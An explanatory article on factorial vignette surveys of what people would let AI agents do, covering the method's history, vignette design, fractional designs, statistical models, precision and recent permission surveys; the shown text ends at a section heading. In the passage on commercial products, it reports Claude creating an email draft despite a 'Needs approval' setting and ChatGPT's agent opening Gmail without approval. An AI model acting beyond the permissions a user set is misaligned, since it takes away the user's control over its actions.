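# Factorial vignette surveys of what people would permit AI agents to do, and how far their answers can be trusted

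## What is a factorial vignette study, and what could it say about AI agents?

A factorial vignette survey, or factorial survey, is a survey experiment in which respondents judge short descriptions of hypothetical situations, called vignettes. The researcher systematically varies several features of the situation across vignettes to measure how much each feature affects the judgments. Sociologists developed the method in the 1970s to study opinions on matters such as social standing and fair pay. More recently, researchers have used vignettes to study AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, files and payments. The answers could help settle which actions an agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it should not take at all.

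### From one action to a set of vignettes

Whether people would let an AI agent delete an old file while tidying a folder for them depends on the details. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, presented two versions of this situation to 113 people without professional software backgrounds. In one, the agent finds something that is clearly junk or a duplicate during a clean-up the user requested. In the other, the agent decides to permanently delete an old record that the user did not ask it to touch. For each version, participants chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never".

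The two versions differ in at least three ways: what the item is worth, whether the deletion is permanent, and whether the user's request covered it. If more people permit the first deletion than the second, we can't tell which difference mattered. This wasn't a problem for Yan's study, which used the answers only to check whether later decisions matched earlier preferences. But someone writing permission rules would need to know, because a rule has to refer to some feature of the action.

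A factorial version changes one feature at a time. Suppose the basic vignette reads: "You asked your agent to tidy a folder. It finds a spreadsheet that you have not opened for four years and is about to delete it." The researcher then adds three sentences, each with two possible wordings.

| Factor | One level | Other level |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | You can restore the file for 30 days. | Nobody can restore the file. |
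| Request | Your instructions mentioned deleting old files. | Your instructions mentioned only sorting files. |
| Content | The file is a duplicate. | The file is the only copy. |

A factor is a feature that varies across vignettes, such as reversibility, and a level is one of its values. Three factors with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 vignettes. The respondent answers each vignette with a rating, which can be a number on a scale from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable" or a choice from a short list like Yan's.

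The eight vignettes cover every combination of features, so the four with a restorable file match the four with an unrestorable file in everything else. The effect of reversibility is therefore the average rating of the first four minus the average rating of the other four. Records of what agents did would rarely allow this comparison, because the files that agents delete in practice are probably junk, recoverable and within the request all at once. Treischl and Wolbring (in *Vignette Analysis*, a 2022 journal issue edited by Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer) call the ability to separate features a main strength of the method. But each added factor multiplies the number of vignettes. A fourth factor with three levels would raise it from eight to 24, and researchers often show each respondent only a selection.

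Many scenario surveys lack this structure. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults about 45 uses of agents. The scenarios differ in several features at once, so the answers can be used to compare tasks but not to isolate the features that make one task more acceptable than another.

### Origins in the study of social judgments

The American sociologist Peter Rossi developed the method. According to NYU Shanghai's summary of a lecture on the subject, his adviser, Paul Lazarsfeld, commented on Rossi's 1951 doctoral dissertation and suggested showing respondents vignettes of fictitious families with varying characteristics. Rossi combined this idea with the factorial experiment, in which the experimenter controls every combination of features. In 1974 he and his colleagues published a study of households' social standing that varied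 the education and occupation of both husband and wife.

Early applications mostly concerned normative judgments, or views about how things ought to be. A typical case is the 1986 General Social Survey, a national survey of US adults, which *A Study of Non-Response and Negative Values on the Factorial Vignettes* (Smith, 1986) describes in detail. Each respondent received ten vignettes about households near or below the poverty line. Those about young families varied ten factors, including the mother's employment, the family's savings and the help it could expect from grandparents, which allowed 270,000 combinations. After each vignette, respondents marked a line from $0 to $600 to answer "What should this family's weekly income be?", a question with no correct answer.

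Researchers later used the same technique to study behaviour. Treischl and Wolbring reviewed 441 publications from 1982 to 2018 and found vignettes in studies of willingness to pay, hiring and medical decisions. In one such study, older people read descriptions of apartments and made hypothetical decisions about moving. In each period of the review, roughly 45% of studies measured what respondents intended to do, so questions about behaviour grew along with the method as a whole and did not displace questions about norms. Questions about behaviour carry an additional risk, because people may not act as they say they will. Treischl and Wolbring consider the evidence on how often this happens inconclusive.

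### Permission rules and the need for defaults

For an agent, the judgment of interest is usually a permission rule, which tells the agent to act alone (allow), seek approval first (ask) or not act (never). Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can set all three kinds of rule, though the last is called "deny". The software around the model enforces these rules, so a user's written instructions influence what the model attempts but don't change what the software permits. When several rules match the same action, deny takes precedence over ask, and ask over allow.

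Products use permission terms differently, so the terms in a questionnaire can be misread. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the approval policy "never" means that the agent never stops to ask. Yan avoided the ambiguity by telling participants that "Never" blocked that kind of action for the rest of the session.

Users cannot write a rule for every action in advance, and many will write none. When no rule covers an action, the agent's software applies a default permission, which the company that makes the agent has usually chosen. Default permissions are part of a wider oversight policy, the rules and checks that determine whether the software runs an action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

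Choosing defaults is hard because people want different things. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. That rule doesn't suit a user who books through a specialist travel service, or one who would never share the details. Asking about everything isn't a safe alternative, because people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

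Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The commercial products tended either to interrupt the user frequently or to rely on an AI reviewer that the user could barely see or control. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that fell under a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions for the browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking for approval.

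Of the five products the researchers observed, Claude's chatbot is the most relevant to surveys. It offered the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", which correspond closely to allow, ask and never. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking for approval, and when the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A survey respondent who chooses "ask" presumably expects to be asked every time, but the product may ask only when the model judges it necessary. Five products over a few weeks are a small sample of a fast-changing market, but this one case is enough to show that "ask" can mean either of these.

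Defaults have also changed since then. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, Claude Code used to start in a mode that asks the user before most file edits, commands and network access. By November 2026, its interactive sessions started in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place, unless the user or their organisation had set a different mode. Anthropic displays a notice the first time a session starts this way. Someone still had to choose the default for people who express no preference, and a survey is one of the few ways to consult them beforehand.

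### Acceptability, preference and intention

A researcher can follow the file-deletion vignette with a question about a normative judgment ("Is it acceptable for an agent to delete this file without asking?"), a preference ("Would you want your agent to delete it without asking?") or an intention ("If your agent asked to delete it, would you approve?"). The same person might find the deletion acceptable in general, want to be asked about their own files, and then approve every request. Yan similarly distinguishes what a task authorises from what a user prefers. Booking the airport ride that the user requested is part of the task, but the user may still want the agent to check before it spends the $35.

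Published questionnaires do not always keep these apart. Yan's deletion items end with "Should it delete it on its own?", which sounds like a question about acceptability, but the answer "Ask me first" expresses a preference. Wu, Yang and colleagues ran a vignette study about sharing personal data with an imagined assistant in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025). One of their four answer options was "Yes, but ask me next time". Anyone who picks it approves one request and also sets a rule for later ones.

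Each of these questions needs its own test of validity. *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research* (Steiner, Atzmüller and Su, 2016) sets out the standard terms. Internal validity is how soundly one can conclude that a change in the vignette caused the change in the ratings. Construct validity is how well the vignettes measure what the researcher means to measure. External validity is how far the results hold for other features, settings, questions and people. Assigning vignettes at random protects internal validity but does much less for the other two. Questions about intentions also raise the issue of behavioural validity, which is how closely survey answers match real decisions in the same situation.

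No later decision can prove a judgment of acceptability wrong, so the test is mainly one of construct validity, meaning whether respondents understood the task and whether their answers stay the same when the wording changes in ways that should not matter. In 891 of the 14,700 welfare vignettes from 1986, respondents marked a "proper" income below what the family already received. Some wanted to punish families they thought undeserving, but in the pretests such answers came most often from people who misunderstood the question and marked the amount of assistance instead of total income. Ratings based on that misunderstanding measured the wrong quantity, even though the researchers had varied the factors carefully.

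Steiner and colleagues found a partial remedy in a study of pay in Austria. They asked respondents for both a fair income and the likely actual income of the same fictitious employees, so they could compare the second answer with official register data. This comparison tests whether people read the vignettes realistically, but it can't check the fairness judgments because no register records fair incomes. *Factorial Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments* (Jasso, 2006) likewise separates beliefs about what is from judgments about what ought to be. A study of AI agents could do the same by asking respondents how often a deleted file turns out to matter, as well as whether the deletion is acceptable.

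Researchers can test a preference more directly by observing which rules people set for their own agents, whether they keep those rules after some weeks of use and whether they regret the results. Yan collected limited evidence of this kind by asking participants to supervise a simulated day and then mark each action that had run as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". The simulation touched no real accounts, so participants had little at stake.

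Researchers should compare stated intentions with approval behaviour, meaning what a person allows or denies when an agent's request appears during a task. The request should closely match the vignette. In Yan's simulated day, for instance, the agent tried to permanently delete an old work timesheet, which resembles the earlier question about an old record. If people's survey answers matched their decisions during the task, that would support using the survey to predict such decisions. It would not show that the decisions were wise, because a hurried person can approve something they neither want nor think acceptable.

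### Level, effect and individual prediction

The same answers can serve three purposes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 65% of respondents would let an agent delete a file that can be restored and 40% would let it delete one that can't. A company might use the overall level of permission, and allow agents to delete restorable files by default because most respondents would. It might use the effect of reversibility, and write rules that take it into account because permission falls by 25 percentage points when a deletion can't be undone. Or it might try to predict an individual's choice, and have the agent ask a user before deleting files because that user chose "ask" in five of six deletion vignettes.

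Hypothetical bias, the difference between answers given without consequences and decisions that have them, can make both figures wrong without changing the difference between them. If it lowers both by the same amount *b*, the true levels are 65 + *b* and 40 + *b*. A default based on either figure is then too strict, but the effect is still (65 + *b*) − (40 + *b*) = 25 points. This holds only if the bias is equal for both figures. Social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers they think others approve of, may well be stronger for permanent deletion, where caution looks responsible. If it lowers the second figure by more than the first, the survey overstates the effect of reversibility by the difference between the two biases. Treischl and Wolbring describe validation studies in which levels differed clearly from real behaviour but effects kept the right direction and relative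 size. They also describe studies with worse or better agreement.

Accurate averages are not enough to predict one person's decisions. If half of all answers are "allow", half the population may allow every deletion and the other half none, or everyone may allow half of them, depending on the file. A few answers from a user would reveal almost everything about that user's next decision in the first case, but very little in the second without the details of the file. Real answers appear to mix the two. *PrivacySIM* (2026), an evaluation of how well language models simulate people's privacy choices, draws on the study by Wu and colleagues and reports large differences both between respondents and within the same respondent across contexts. Few items received uniform answers. For data sharing, at least, a single default would therefore contradict many users even if it matched the majority exactly.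 To address this, Wu and colleagues predicted each user's permissions from a limited set of that user's earlier decisions.

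## How are the scenarios built and the answers analysed?

To build a factorial survey, the researcher chooses the factors, words their levels and removes combinations that make no sense. The researcher then decides whether to use all the remaining vignettes or only some, divides them into sets called decks, and assigns these to respondents at random. These choices determine which levels, effects and individual differences the researcher can study.

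This section follows one invented survey through the procedure. Its basic vignette reads: "Your agent is helping you plan your month. It is about to book you a place on a weekend first-aid course." Each of the survey's five factors adds one more sentence.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Request | You asked it to book a place. / You asked it only to look for courses. |
| Reversibility | You can cancel later and get back anything you paid. / You cannot cancel later or get back anything you paid. |
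| Cost | The place costs $0. / $20. / $200. |
| Visibility | Only the organiser will see your name. / The other participants will see your name. |
| Data | The form contains your name and email address. / The form also contains details of a medical condition. |

The levels combine into 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 vignettes. Each of 600 respondents judges eight of them by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never", which gives 4,800 answers.

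### Choosing factors and writing levels

When the statistician Ronald Fisher argued for factorial experiments in agriculture, he held that varying several factors together yields more knowledge and more precision from the same number of observations, according to the historical review *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026). Varying factors together also shows whether the effect of one depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. In the booking survey, all 4,800 answers count towards the estimate for each of the five factors, whereas five separate surveys, one per factor, would have 960 answers each.

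Researchers can find candidate factors in theory or in what the technology does. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2018) used both in *User Comfort with Android Background Resource Accesses in Different Contexts*, a study of how people felt about smartphone apps that collect data without any visible sign. They reviewed earlier research, then examined the code of 20 popular apps to see when such collection happened. Their two main factors were when an app accessed the data and why. For a survey about AI agents' permissions, researchers could look for factors in logs of agents' actions.

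The sentence for each level must change only one thing and fit every sentence it can appear with. If the reversible level of the booking vignette read "Everything about this booking can be undone," it would contradict the version in which the other participants have already seen the respondent's name. The wording in the table therefore limits reversibility to the booking and the money.

Respondents may fill in features that a vignette leaves out. If the vignette did not mention cost, people might assume that a booking they can't cancel is expensive, and the estimated effect of reversibility would include the effect of the imagined price. Treischl and Wolbring, in the issue edited by Verneuer-Emre and colleagues, describe this as a failure of information equivalence, the assumption that respondents who read different versions picture the same situation in every other respect. Adding factors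 reduces the guessing but makes the vignette harder to read. The usual recommendation is about seven factors, and studies published since 2006 have used 5.7 on average.

Pilots help to find the remaining faults. Votipka and colleagues had nine people think aloud while answering, and revised the questionnaire after each one. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) used one internal and four formal pilots. One pilot forced participants to spend at least five seconds on each vignette, which made the survey considerably longer and lowered participants' approval of it. The researchers dropped the rule and recorded response times instead. Researchers can also screen whole scenarios in advance. *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (2025) had a panel rank candidate scenarios for relevance, plausibility and ease of understanding.

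### Removing impossible combinations

Some combinations are absurd however they are worded, such as Treischl and Wolbring's example of a professor without a school degree. Respondents who see one may stop paying attention or taking the survey seriously. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, excluded such cases from an experiment on immigration. They gave every research scientist and doctor at least two years of college, and let people flee persecution only from countries where that was plausible.

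Excluding some combinations of levels means the factors are no longer independent in the vignettes that remain. Suppose the researcher in the booking survey drops free bookings that can't be cancelled because they seem too odd. That removes eight of the 48 vignettes. The bookings that can be cancelled now cost $73 on average, and those that can't cost $110, so a plain comparison of the two groups would partly measure the effect of price. The researcher can avoid this by comparing them only at $20 and $200, where both versions exist, but the result then doesn't cover free bookings. Where possible, rewording a level is better than deleting combinations, and the example keeps all 48 vignettes.

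Votipka and colleagues cut much more, keeping 52 of 120 possible combinations. The 120 came from two imaginary apps (for dating and ride sharing), three kinds of data (location, contacts and text messages), four triggers and five reasons. Some of the combinations they dropped were redundant. For example, "no reason given" makes no sense when the user presses a button that says what the data are for. Others were merely less relevant to their hypotheses. Because of these cuts, the ride-sharing app never accessed data directly after the user pressed a button, so the study can't show whether the user's own action matters as much for that app as for the dating app. The researchers warned that they might have missed interactions between factors.

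### Selecting a fraction of the combinations

Seven factors with four levels each give 16,384 possible vignettes, so a researcher has to select a fraction of them. A careless selection can confound two effects, meaning that they change together across the chosen vignettes and no analysis can separate them.

This example uses only three factors from the booking survey: request, reversibility and data. They have eight combinations, and the researcher picks the four below. The percentages are invented: half the respondents allow a booking that they both requested and can cancel, 30% allow any other booking, and the medical details don't affect anyone's answer.

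| Request | Reversibility | Data | Would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | Can cancel | Medical details | 50% |
| Requested | Cannot cancel | Name and email only | 30% |
| Not requested | Can cancel | Name and email only | 30% |
| Not requested | Cannot cancel | Medical details | 30% |

This selection cannot separate the effect of medical details from the interaction between request and reversibility, even though each level appears twice and no two factors are correlated. In these four vignettes, the medical details appear exactly when request and reversibility are both favourable or both unfavourable, so the two effects are the same comparison. The average is 40% with medical details and 30% without. The researcher would conclude that including medical details makes people more permissive, but the interaction causes the difference.

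Statisticians grade fractional designs by their resolution. In a resolution III design, like the one in the table, the effects of single factors are not confounded with each other but are confounded with interactions between two factors. In a resolution IV design, single-factor effects are also separate from two-factor interactions, but some of those interactions are confounded with one another. A resolution V design separates all single-factor effects and all two-factor interactions. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) varied four two-level features of how a writer had used AI, and used a resolution IV design to reduce the 16 combinations to eight. If the booking survey did the same with its four two-level factors, the interaction of request with reversibility would be indistinguishable from that of visibility with data. To attribute an effect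 to one of these interactions, a researcher would have to argue that the other was negligible.

Many researchers now leave the selection to a computer that searches for a D-efficient design. The search looks for vignettes that estimate all the chosen effects as precisely as possible. This means keeping the factors uncorrelated (orthogonality) and giving each level equal frequency (level balance). The usual measure is

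D-efficiency = 100 × |X′X|^(1/p) / n

where n is the number of selected vignettes, p is the number of quantities to estimate, including the intercept, and X is a table with one row per vignette and one column per quantity. The determinant |X′X| grows as the vignettes provide more independent information. A perfectly balanced and uncorrelated design scores 100, and the literature generally accepts anything above 90.

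A design can meet that threshold even when its factors are clearly correlated. Suppose eight vignettes vary only request and reversibility. In three the booking was requested and can be cancelled, in three neither is true, and each of the two mixed combinations appears once. With levels coded as +1 and −1, the determinant is 8 × (8² − 4²) = 384, its cube root is 7.27, and the D-efficiency is 100 × 7.27 / 8 = 91, but the two factors have a correlation of 0.5. A researcher should therefore check the correlations as well as the score.

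The score also covers only the effects that the researcher told the software to consider. Kleinewiese, in the same journal issue as Treischl and Wolbring, tested this with eight two-level factors, which have 256 combinations. She asked a widely used program for fractions of 16 vignettes that would keep one, three or five particular interactions separate. All three scored a perfect 100 and should have had resolution IV. In each, however, some interactions that she had not specified were confounded with the effects of single factors, which makes the designs resolution III. She advises using resolution V where possible and otherwise publishing the list of confounded effects. For three sets of factors with 256, 512 and 1,024 combinations, she found adequate resolution V designs with 128, 128 and 256 vignettes, a half or a quarter of the full set.

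Drawing vignettes at random is the older alternative. Treischl and Wolbring found that 71% of the studies published from 2000 to 2004 used random draws, but only 25% of those published after 2014 did. A new random draw for each respondent works well when there are many respondents, because chance correlations shrink as the number of different vignettes grows. If all respondents share a single small draw, large chance correlations can remain.

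The booking survey can use all 48 vignettes. With 4,800 answers, each vignette receives 100, far above the minimum of five that Kleinewiese recommends. Using only half the vignettes would not reduce the number of respondents needed, and it would make some interactions impossible to separate.

### Dividing the vignettes into decks

Few people would judge 48 bookings carefully, so the researcher divides them into six decks of eight and gives each deck to 100 respondents. Ideally, every deck contains the same mix of levels. Four of the factors can split evenly, with four vignettes at each level, but cost has three levels and eight is not divisible by three. Each deck must therefore contain two of the prices three times and the third price twice. Eight decks of six would solve this, but each person would give two fewer answers.

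Dividing the vignettes into decks also creates some confounding. A set of 48 vignettes allows 47 independent comparisons, and if it is split into six decks, five of these coincide with differences between decks. A good split makes those five complicated interactions that nobody expects to matter. They can still be estimated if the decks are assigned to respondents at random, but less precisely, because the estimates rely on comparing different people.

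Petzold (2022), in *Factorial Survey Experiments in the Sociology of Education*, points out that random assignment also keeps the factors from being mixed up with respondents' characteristics. If people could choose their deck, cautious respondents might pick the one that looked safest, and their caution would appear to be an effect of the deck's contents.

Dividing vignettes into sets can easily go wrong, as it did in a study of smart homes. In *More than just informed*, Chiang, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked 360 US adults about devices that record people who don't own them, such as a plumber working near a smart speaker. They wrote six vignettes and arranged them in six sets of three, each meant to include at most two cameras. Because of a programming mistake, one set had three cameras and another had none. They disclosed the error and found no significant difference in ratings between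 those two sets and the others.

A more serious problem, which rearranging the sets could not fix, was that the study's only motion sensor was in the home of a newly married couple. Ratings changed most in this vignette, but the data can't show whether the device or the marriage was the reason. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged this problem and that their study did not use a full factorial design.

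The researchers varied consent, the feature of greatest interest, more carefully. After a respondent had rated the acceptability of a vignette from 1 to 7, a new sentence weakened one of six aspects of consent, chosen at random. For example, the person being recorded might have felt pressured or been unable to delete the data. The respondent then rated the vignette again. Across 1,080 pairs of ratings, the second rating was the same as the first in 58%, lower in 39% and higher in 3%, and the average fell from 4.44 to 3.67. Pressure lowered ratings most, by an average of about 1.4 points, and being unable to specify what the device recorded lowered them least, by about 0.4.

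These figures depend partly on what respondents had already assumed. One participant left a rating unchanged because they had assumed from the start that the person couldn't specify such details. A small change can therefore mean either that a feature is unimportant or that people already expected it. The same ambiguity would arise if an agent survey first described a booking and only later revealed that the user had not asked for it.

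### One vignette or several, ratings or choices

Votipka and colleagues gave each of their 2,198 participants a single vignette, so earlier vignettes could not influence anyone's answer, but each of the 52 conditions had only 40 to 45 answers. If a third of 42 people say they are comfortable, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The study could compare reasons and triggers by pooling many conditions, but its estimates for any one combination were imprecise.

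Most researchers ask each respondent for several judgments. In Treischl and Wolbring's review, 86% of studies did so, with an average of nine vignettes per person and a maximum of 110. Each respondent then serves as their own comparison, so the study needs far fewer people. This assumes no carryover, meaning that a person's answer to one vignette does not depend on the others they have seen. Order effects and fatigue can break this assumption. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest comparing answers to the first task with answers to later ones, and using only the first if they differ.

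Respondents can also choose between two descriptions instead of rating each one. Paired choices are the most common form of conjoint experiment, a method from marketing research that is related to the factorial survey. In July 2012 Hainmueller and colleagues showed each of 311 people six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates, who varied in eight attributes, including religion, income and military service. Participants chose one candidate from each pair and then rated both from 1 to 7. Choosing one candidate resembles voting in an election, where a voter can't support both.

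A forced choice between two actions can be used to estimate the effects of factors, but not the overall level of permission. Respondents could answer "Which of these two bookings would you rather let your agent make alone?" even if they would forbid both. Because they always select one of the two, the average selection rate is 50% whatever they think of agents. A company that wants to set defaults needs a separate judgment of each action, so the booking survey uses "allow", "ask" and "never".

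### From answers to effects

For a first analysis, the researcher can record "allow" as 1 and the other two answers as 0. Each answer then has four parts:

answer = intercept + factor effects + person term + error

In symbols, for respondent *i* and vignette *j*:

y_ij = β₀ + β₁·unrequested + β₂·irreversible + β₃·$20 + β₄·$200 + β₅·visible + β₆·sensitive + u_i + e_ij

Each factor variable is 1 if the vignette has that feature and 0 otherwise. The intercept β₀ is the share of people who would allow the most harmless version, in which they requested the booking, it is free, they can cancel it, only the organiser sees it and it includes no medical details. If β₂ is −0.25, the share who would allow the booking falls by 25 percentage points when they can't cancel it. The person term u_i is positive for people who are more permissive than average and negative for stricter people. The error e_ij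 is the variation that the other terms don't explain. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines effects that are the same for everyone with a term that varies from person to person.

The person term matters because eight answers from one respondent are not eight independent pieces of evidence. In Treischl and Wolbring's review, the share of articles that ignored this fell from 46% for 2000–2004 to 5% for 2015–2018. Researchers can also handle the problem with an ordinary regression if they treat each respondent, rather than each answer, as independent when calculating standard errors.

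Combining "ask" with "never" discards information that a permission rule needs. An ordered model keeps all three answers. It places every respondent's permissiveness towards a vignette on a hidden scale with two thresholds. Below the lower one the answer is "never", between the two it is "ask", and above the upper one it is "allow". With a logistic error and both thresholds written as κ, the formulas are

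P(never) = 1 / (1 + exp(η − κ₁)) and P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(κ₂ − η))

where η is the sum of the factor effects and the person term, and "ask" takes the rest. Let the thresholds be −1 and 1. For a typical person and a vignette with η = 0, the probabilities are 27% never, 46% ask and 27% allow. If the loss of the right to cancel lowers η by 1, they become 50%, 38% and 12%.

Here a single number describes a factor's effect on both the move from "allow" to "ask" and the move from "ask" to "never". That may be wrong for agents. A price of $200 could lead many people to want to be asked without leading anyone to forbid the booking. To check, the researcher can run two separate analyses, "allow" against the rest and "never" against the rest, and compare each factor's effect in the two. If the effects differ, the researcher should report the two results separately, since they bear on different rules.

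Votipka and colleagues fitted an ordered model to answers on a five-point comfort scale and reported odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Sharing data with advertisers had an odds ratio of 0.34 compared with keeping it on the phone to personalise the app, so sharing cut the odds of a more comfortable answer by about two thirds. Sending the data to the app company's own server had a ratio of 0.88, which was not significantly different from 1. Access to text messages had a ratio of 0.12 compared with access to location. Neither the type of app nor any interaction remained in the final model, although with about 42 people per condition the study could have missed a modest interaction.

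The change in percentage points implied by an odds ratio depends on the starting percentage. If 50% of people are comfortable at the start, a ratio of 0.34 reduces this to 25%, but if 90% are comfortable, it reduces it to 75%. Estimating how many users would object therefore requires an accurate starting percentage as well as the odds ratio. Votipka and colleagues relied only on comparisons between conditions, because participants who weren't really using the app might have overstated or understated their discomfort.

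### The average marginal component effect

Hainmueller and colleagues proposed the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is expressed in percentage points and does not require a model of how people decide. The AMCE of a level is the change in the average answer when that level replaces another, averaged over all combinations of the remaining factors. To calculate the AMCE of reversibility in the booking survey, the researcher takes the 24 pairs of vignettes that differ only in whether the user can cancel, finds the difference in permission for each pair and averages the 24 differences.

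When the factors vary independently, this average effect equals the difference between two averages. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) shows that ordinary regression recovers it even when factors interact. The proof assumes that levels are drawn at random, but the result also holds for the 48 vignettes because each occurs equally often. β₂ therefore gives the correct average effect of reversibility, even if that effect differs between vignettes.

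But an average effect can hide large differences between situations. Suppose losing the right to cancel lowers permission by 10 points for a free booking, 20 points at $20 and 45 points at $200. The AMCE is the mean of the three, 25 points, which doesn't describe the effect at any of the prices well. It also gives each price equal weight because the survey used each equally often. If most real bookings were free, the average effect in practice would be smaller, and the researcher could reweight the results to match. The three separate figures would be more useful for writing a rule, since they suggest that the agent should ask about irreversible bookings mainly when they are expensive.

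The AMCE also averages over respondents. A factor with no average effect might be irrelevant to everyone, or it might make half the respondents more permissive and the other half less.

### How precise are levels and effects?

The same 4,800 answers estimate effects and levels with different precision because some of the variation in answers comes from stable differences between people. The share that does is called the intraclass correlation. If it is 0.3 and the total variance of an answer is σ², the person term accounts for 0.3σ² and the error for 0.7σ².

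To estimate the overall level, the researcher averages each person's eight answers. Averaging reduces the error but not the person term, which is the same in all eight answers. The variance of one person's average is 0.3σ² + 0.7σ²/8 = 0.3875σ², whereas the average of eight answers from eight different people would have a variance of σ²/8 = 0.125σ². The ratio, 0.3875/0.125 = 3.1, is the design effect. The general formula is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the intraclass correlation, so here it is 1 + 7 × 0.3. The 4,800 answers therefore estimate the level only as precisely as 4,800/3.1, or about 1,550, independent answers would.

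To estimate the effect of reversibility, the researcher subtracts each person's average for the four bookings they can't cancel from their average for the four they can. The person term is in both averages, so it drops out. The difference has a variance of 0.7σ² × (1/4 + 1/4) = 0.35σ², compared with 0.5σ² if all eight answers came from different people. Repeated answers therefore make this estimate more precise, with 0.7 times the variance.

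The table gives the resulting 95% margins of error in percentage points, for a share near 50%.

| Design | Answers | Overall level | Effect of reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 people, one vignette each | 600 | ± 4.0 | ± 8.0 |
| 600 people, eight vignettes each | 4,800 | ± 2.5 | ± 2.4 |
| 4,800 people, one vignette each | 4,800 | ± 1.4 | ± 2.8 |

To match the second row with one vignette per person, the researcher would need about 1,550 people for the level but almost 6,900 for the effect. The second row's 2.4-point margin for the effect is somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that reversibility matters equally to everyone. If its effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin would be about 2.9 points. Standard errors clustered by respondent include this extra uncertainty, as does a mixed model that lets the effect vary between people, but a model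 with only a person term leaves it out.

The booking survey is about as large as most conjoint studies. Molitor and colleagues cite a review in which the middle half of such studies had 3,000 to 11,000 judgments (respondents multiplied by tasks) and found effects of roughly 2 to 12 points. The booking survey would detect most effects in that range but could easily miss one of 2 points.

These margins hold only if the researcher fixes the number of respondents in advance. Molitor and colleagues simulated a conjoint experiment in which no attribute had any effect, and checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. With conventional tests, one attribute falsely appeared to have a significant effect at some point in about 35% of the simulations, instead of the intended 5%. Molitor and colleagues offer tests that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results,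 but these give wider intervals at any given sample size.

Estimates for individual respondents are less precise. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the average of a person's eight answers has a reliability of 8 × 0.3 / 3.1 = 0.77, so about three quarters of the variation between people's averages reflects real differences in permissiveness. If a respondent allows seven of the eight bookings in a deck where the average is four, they are 37.5 points above average, and the model's best estimate of their true position is 0.77 × 37.5, or about 29 points above. A person's response to a single factor, such as whether the booking can be cancelled, is much harder to estimate. Comparing four of their bookings with the other four gives a standard error of about 30 points, which is larger than the average effect in the example.

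## What do people say they want agents to do?

Recent surveys suggest that most people would let AI agents do a good part of many everyday tasks, but want an agent to ask before it shares sensitive data or takes an important step. The surveys offer much weaker evidence on which features of an action make people want to be asked, because nearly all of them, unlike the invented booking survey, present scenarios that differ in many ways at once. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have crossed features such as stakes, reversibility and the user's request to measure how each affects what people permit an agent to do. The closest study covers only the messages an agent sends.

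### How much people would permit

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu and colleagues surveyed US adults online, asking them to imagine training a personal assistant. The 203 people who gave usable answers each received 20 permission questions, in which the assistant needed data to carry out a request, such as retrieving last year's tax details. For each piece of data, respondents chose "always share", "never share" or one of two middle options, which allowed or refused the current request and had the assistant ask again the next time. They may have been more cautious because they had already answered questions about privacy and because every permission question warned that the assistant or its tools might collect unnecessary data.

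The most common answer, at 55.5%, was to have the assistant ask again, while 33.8% of answers were "always share" and 10.7% were "never share". "Always share" ranged from 55.6% in entertainment to 22.2% in finance, and "never share" rose from 2.9% in entertainment to 16.9% in finance. The remaining 61% or so of finance answers were to ask again.

Wheeler and colleagues covered more kinds of task, with five scenarios in each of nine domains. Each of their 289 respondents judged one randomly chosen scenario per domain. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from "None" (0) to "The entire amount" (4). Travel had the highest average (2.40), followed by communication (2.37), and mental health had the lowest (1.51). Across all domains, 15.0% of answers were "The entire amount" and 16.0% were "None". These answers can't be read as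 permission rules, because someone who wants an agent to make a whole booking may still want it to check before paying.

Four domains appear in both studies under similar names.

| Domain | Always share data (Wu and colleagues) | Never share data (Wu and colleagues) | Amount of task for AI, 0–4 (Wheeler and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 48.9% | 7.7% | 1.95 |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 2.40 |
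| Work | 30.8% | 8.6% | 1.96 |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 2.07 |

Health ranks first of the four in one study and last in the other. This may be because the studies asked different questions, but it may also be because they used different scenarios. Wu and colleagues' health questions involved tools such as a fitness tracker, a diet planner and hospital booking, whereas Wheeler and colleagues included an AI that suggests diagnoses from symptoms. A company setting a default for "health" could conclude that it should be looser than the default for travel or stricter, depending on which study it read.

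An average can also hide a split in the answers. In Wheeler and colleagues' finance scenarios, respondents handed over the entire task in 17.0% of answers, the third-highest share of any domain, but none of it in 18.7%, the second-highest.

### Why differences between domains have no clear cause

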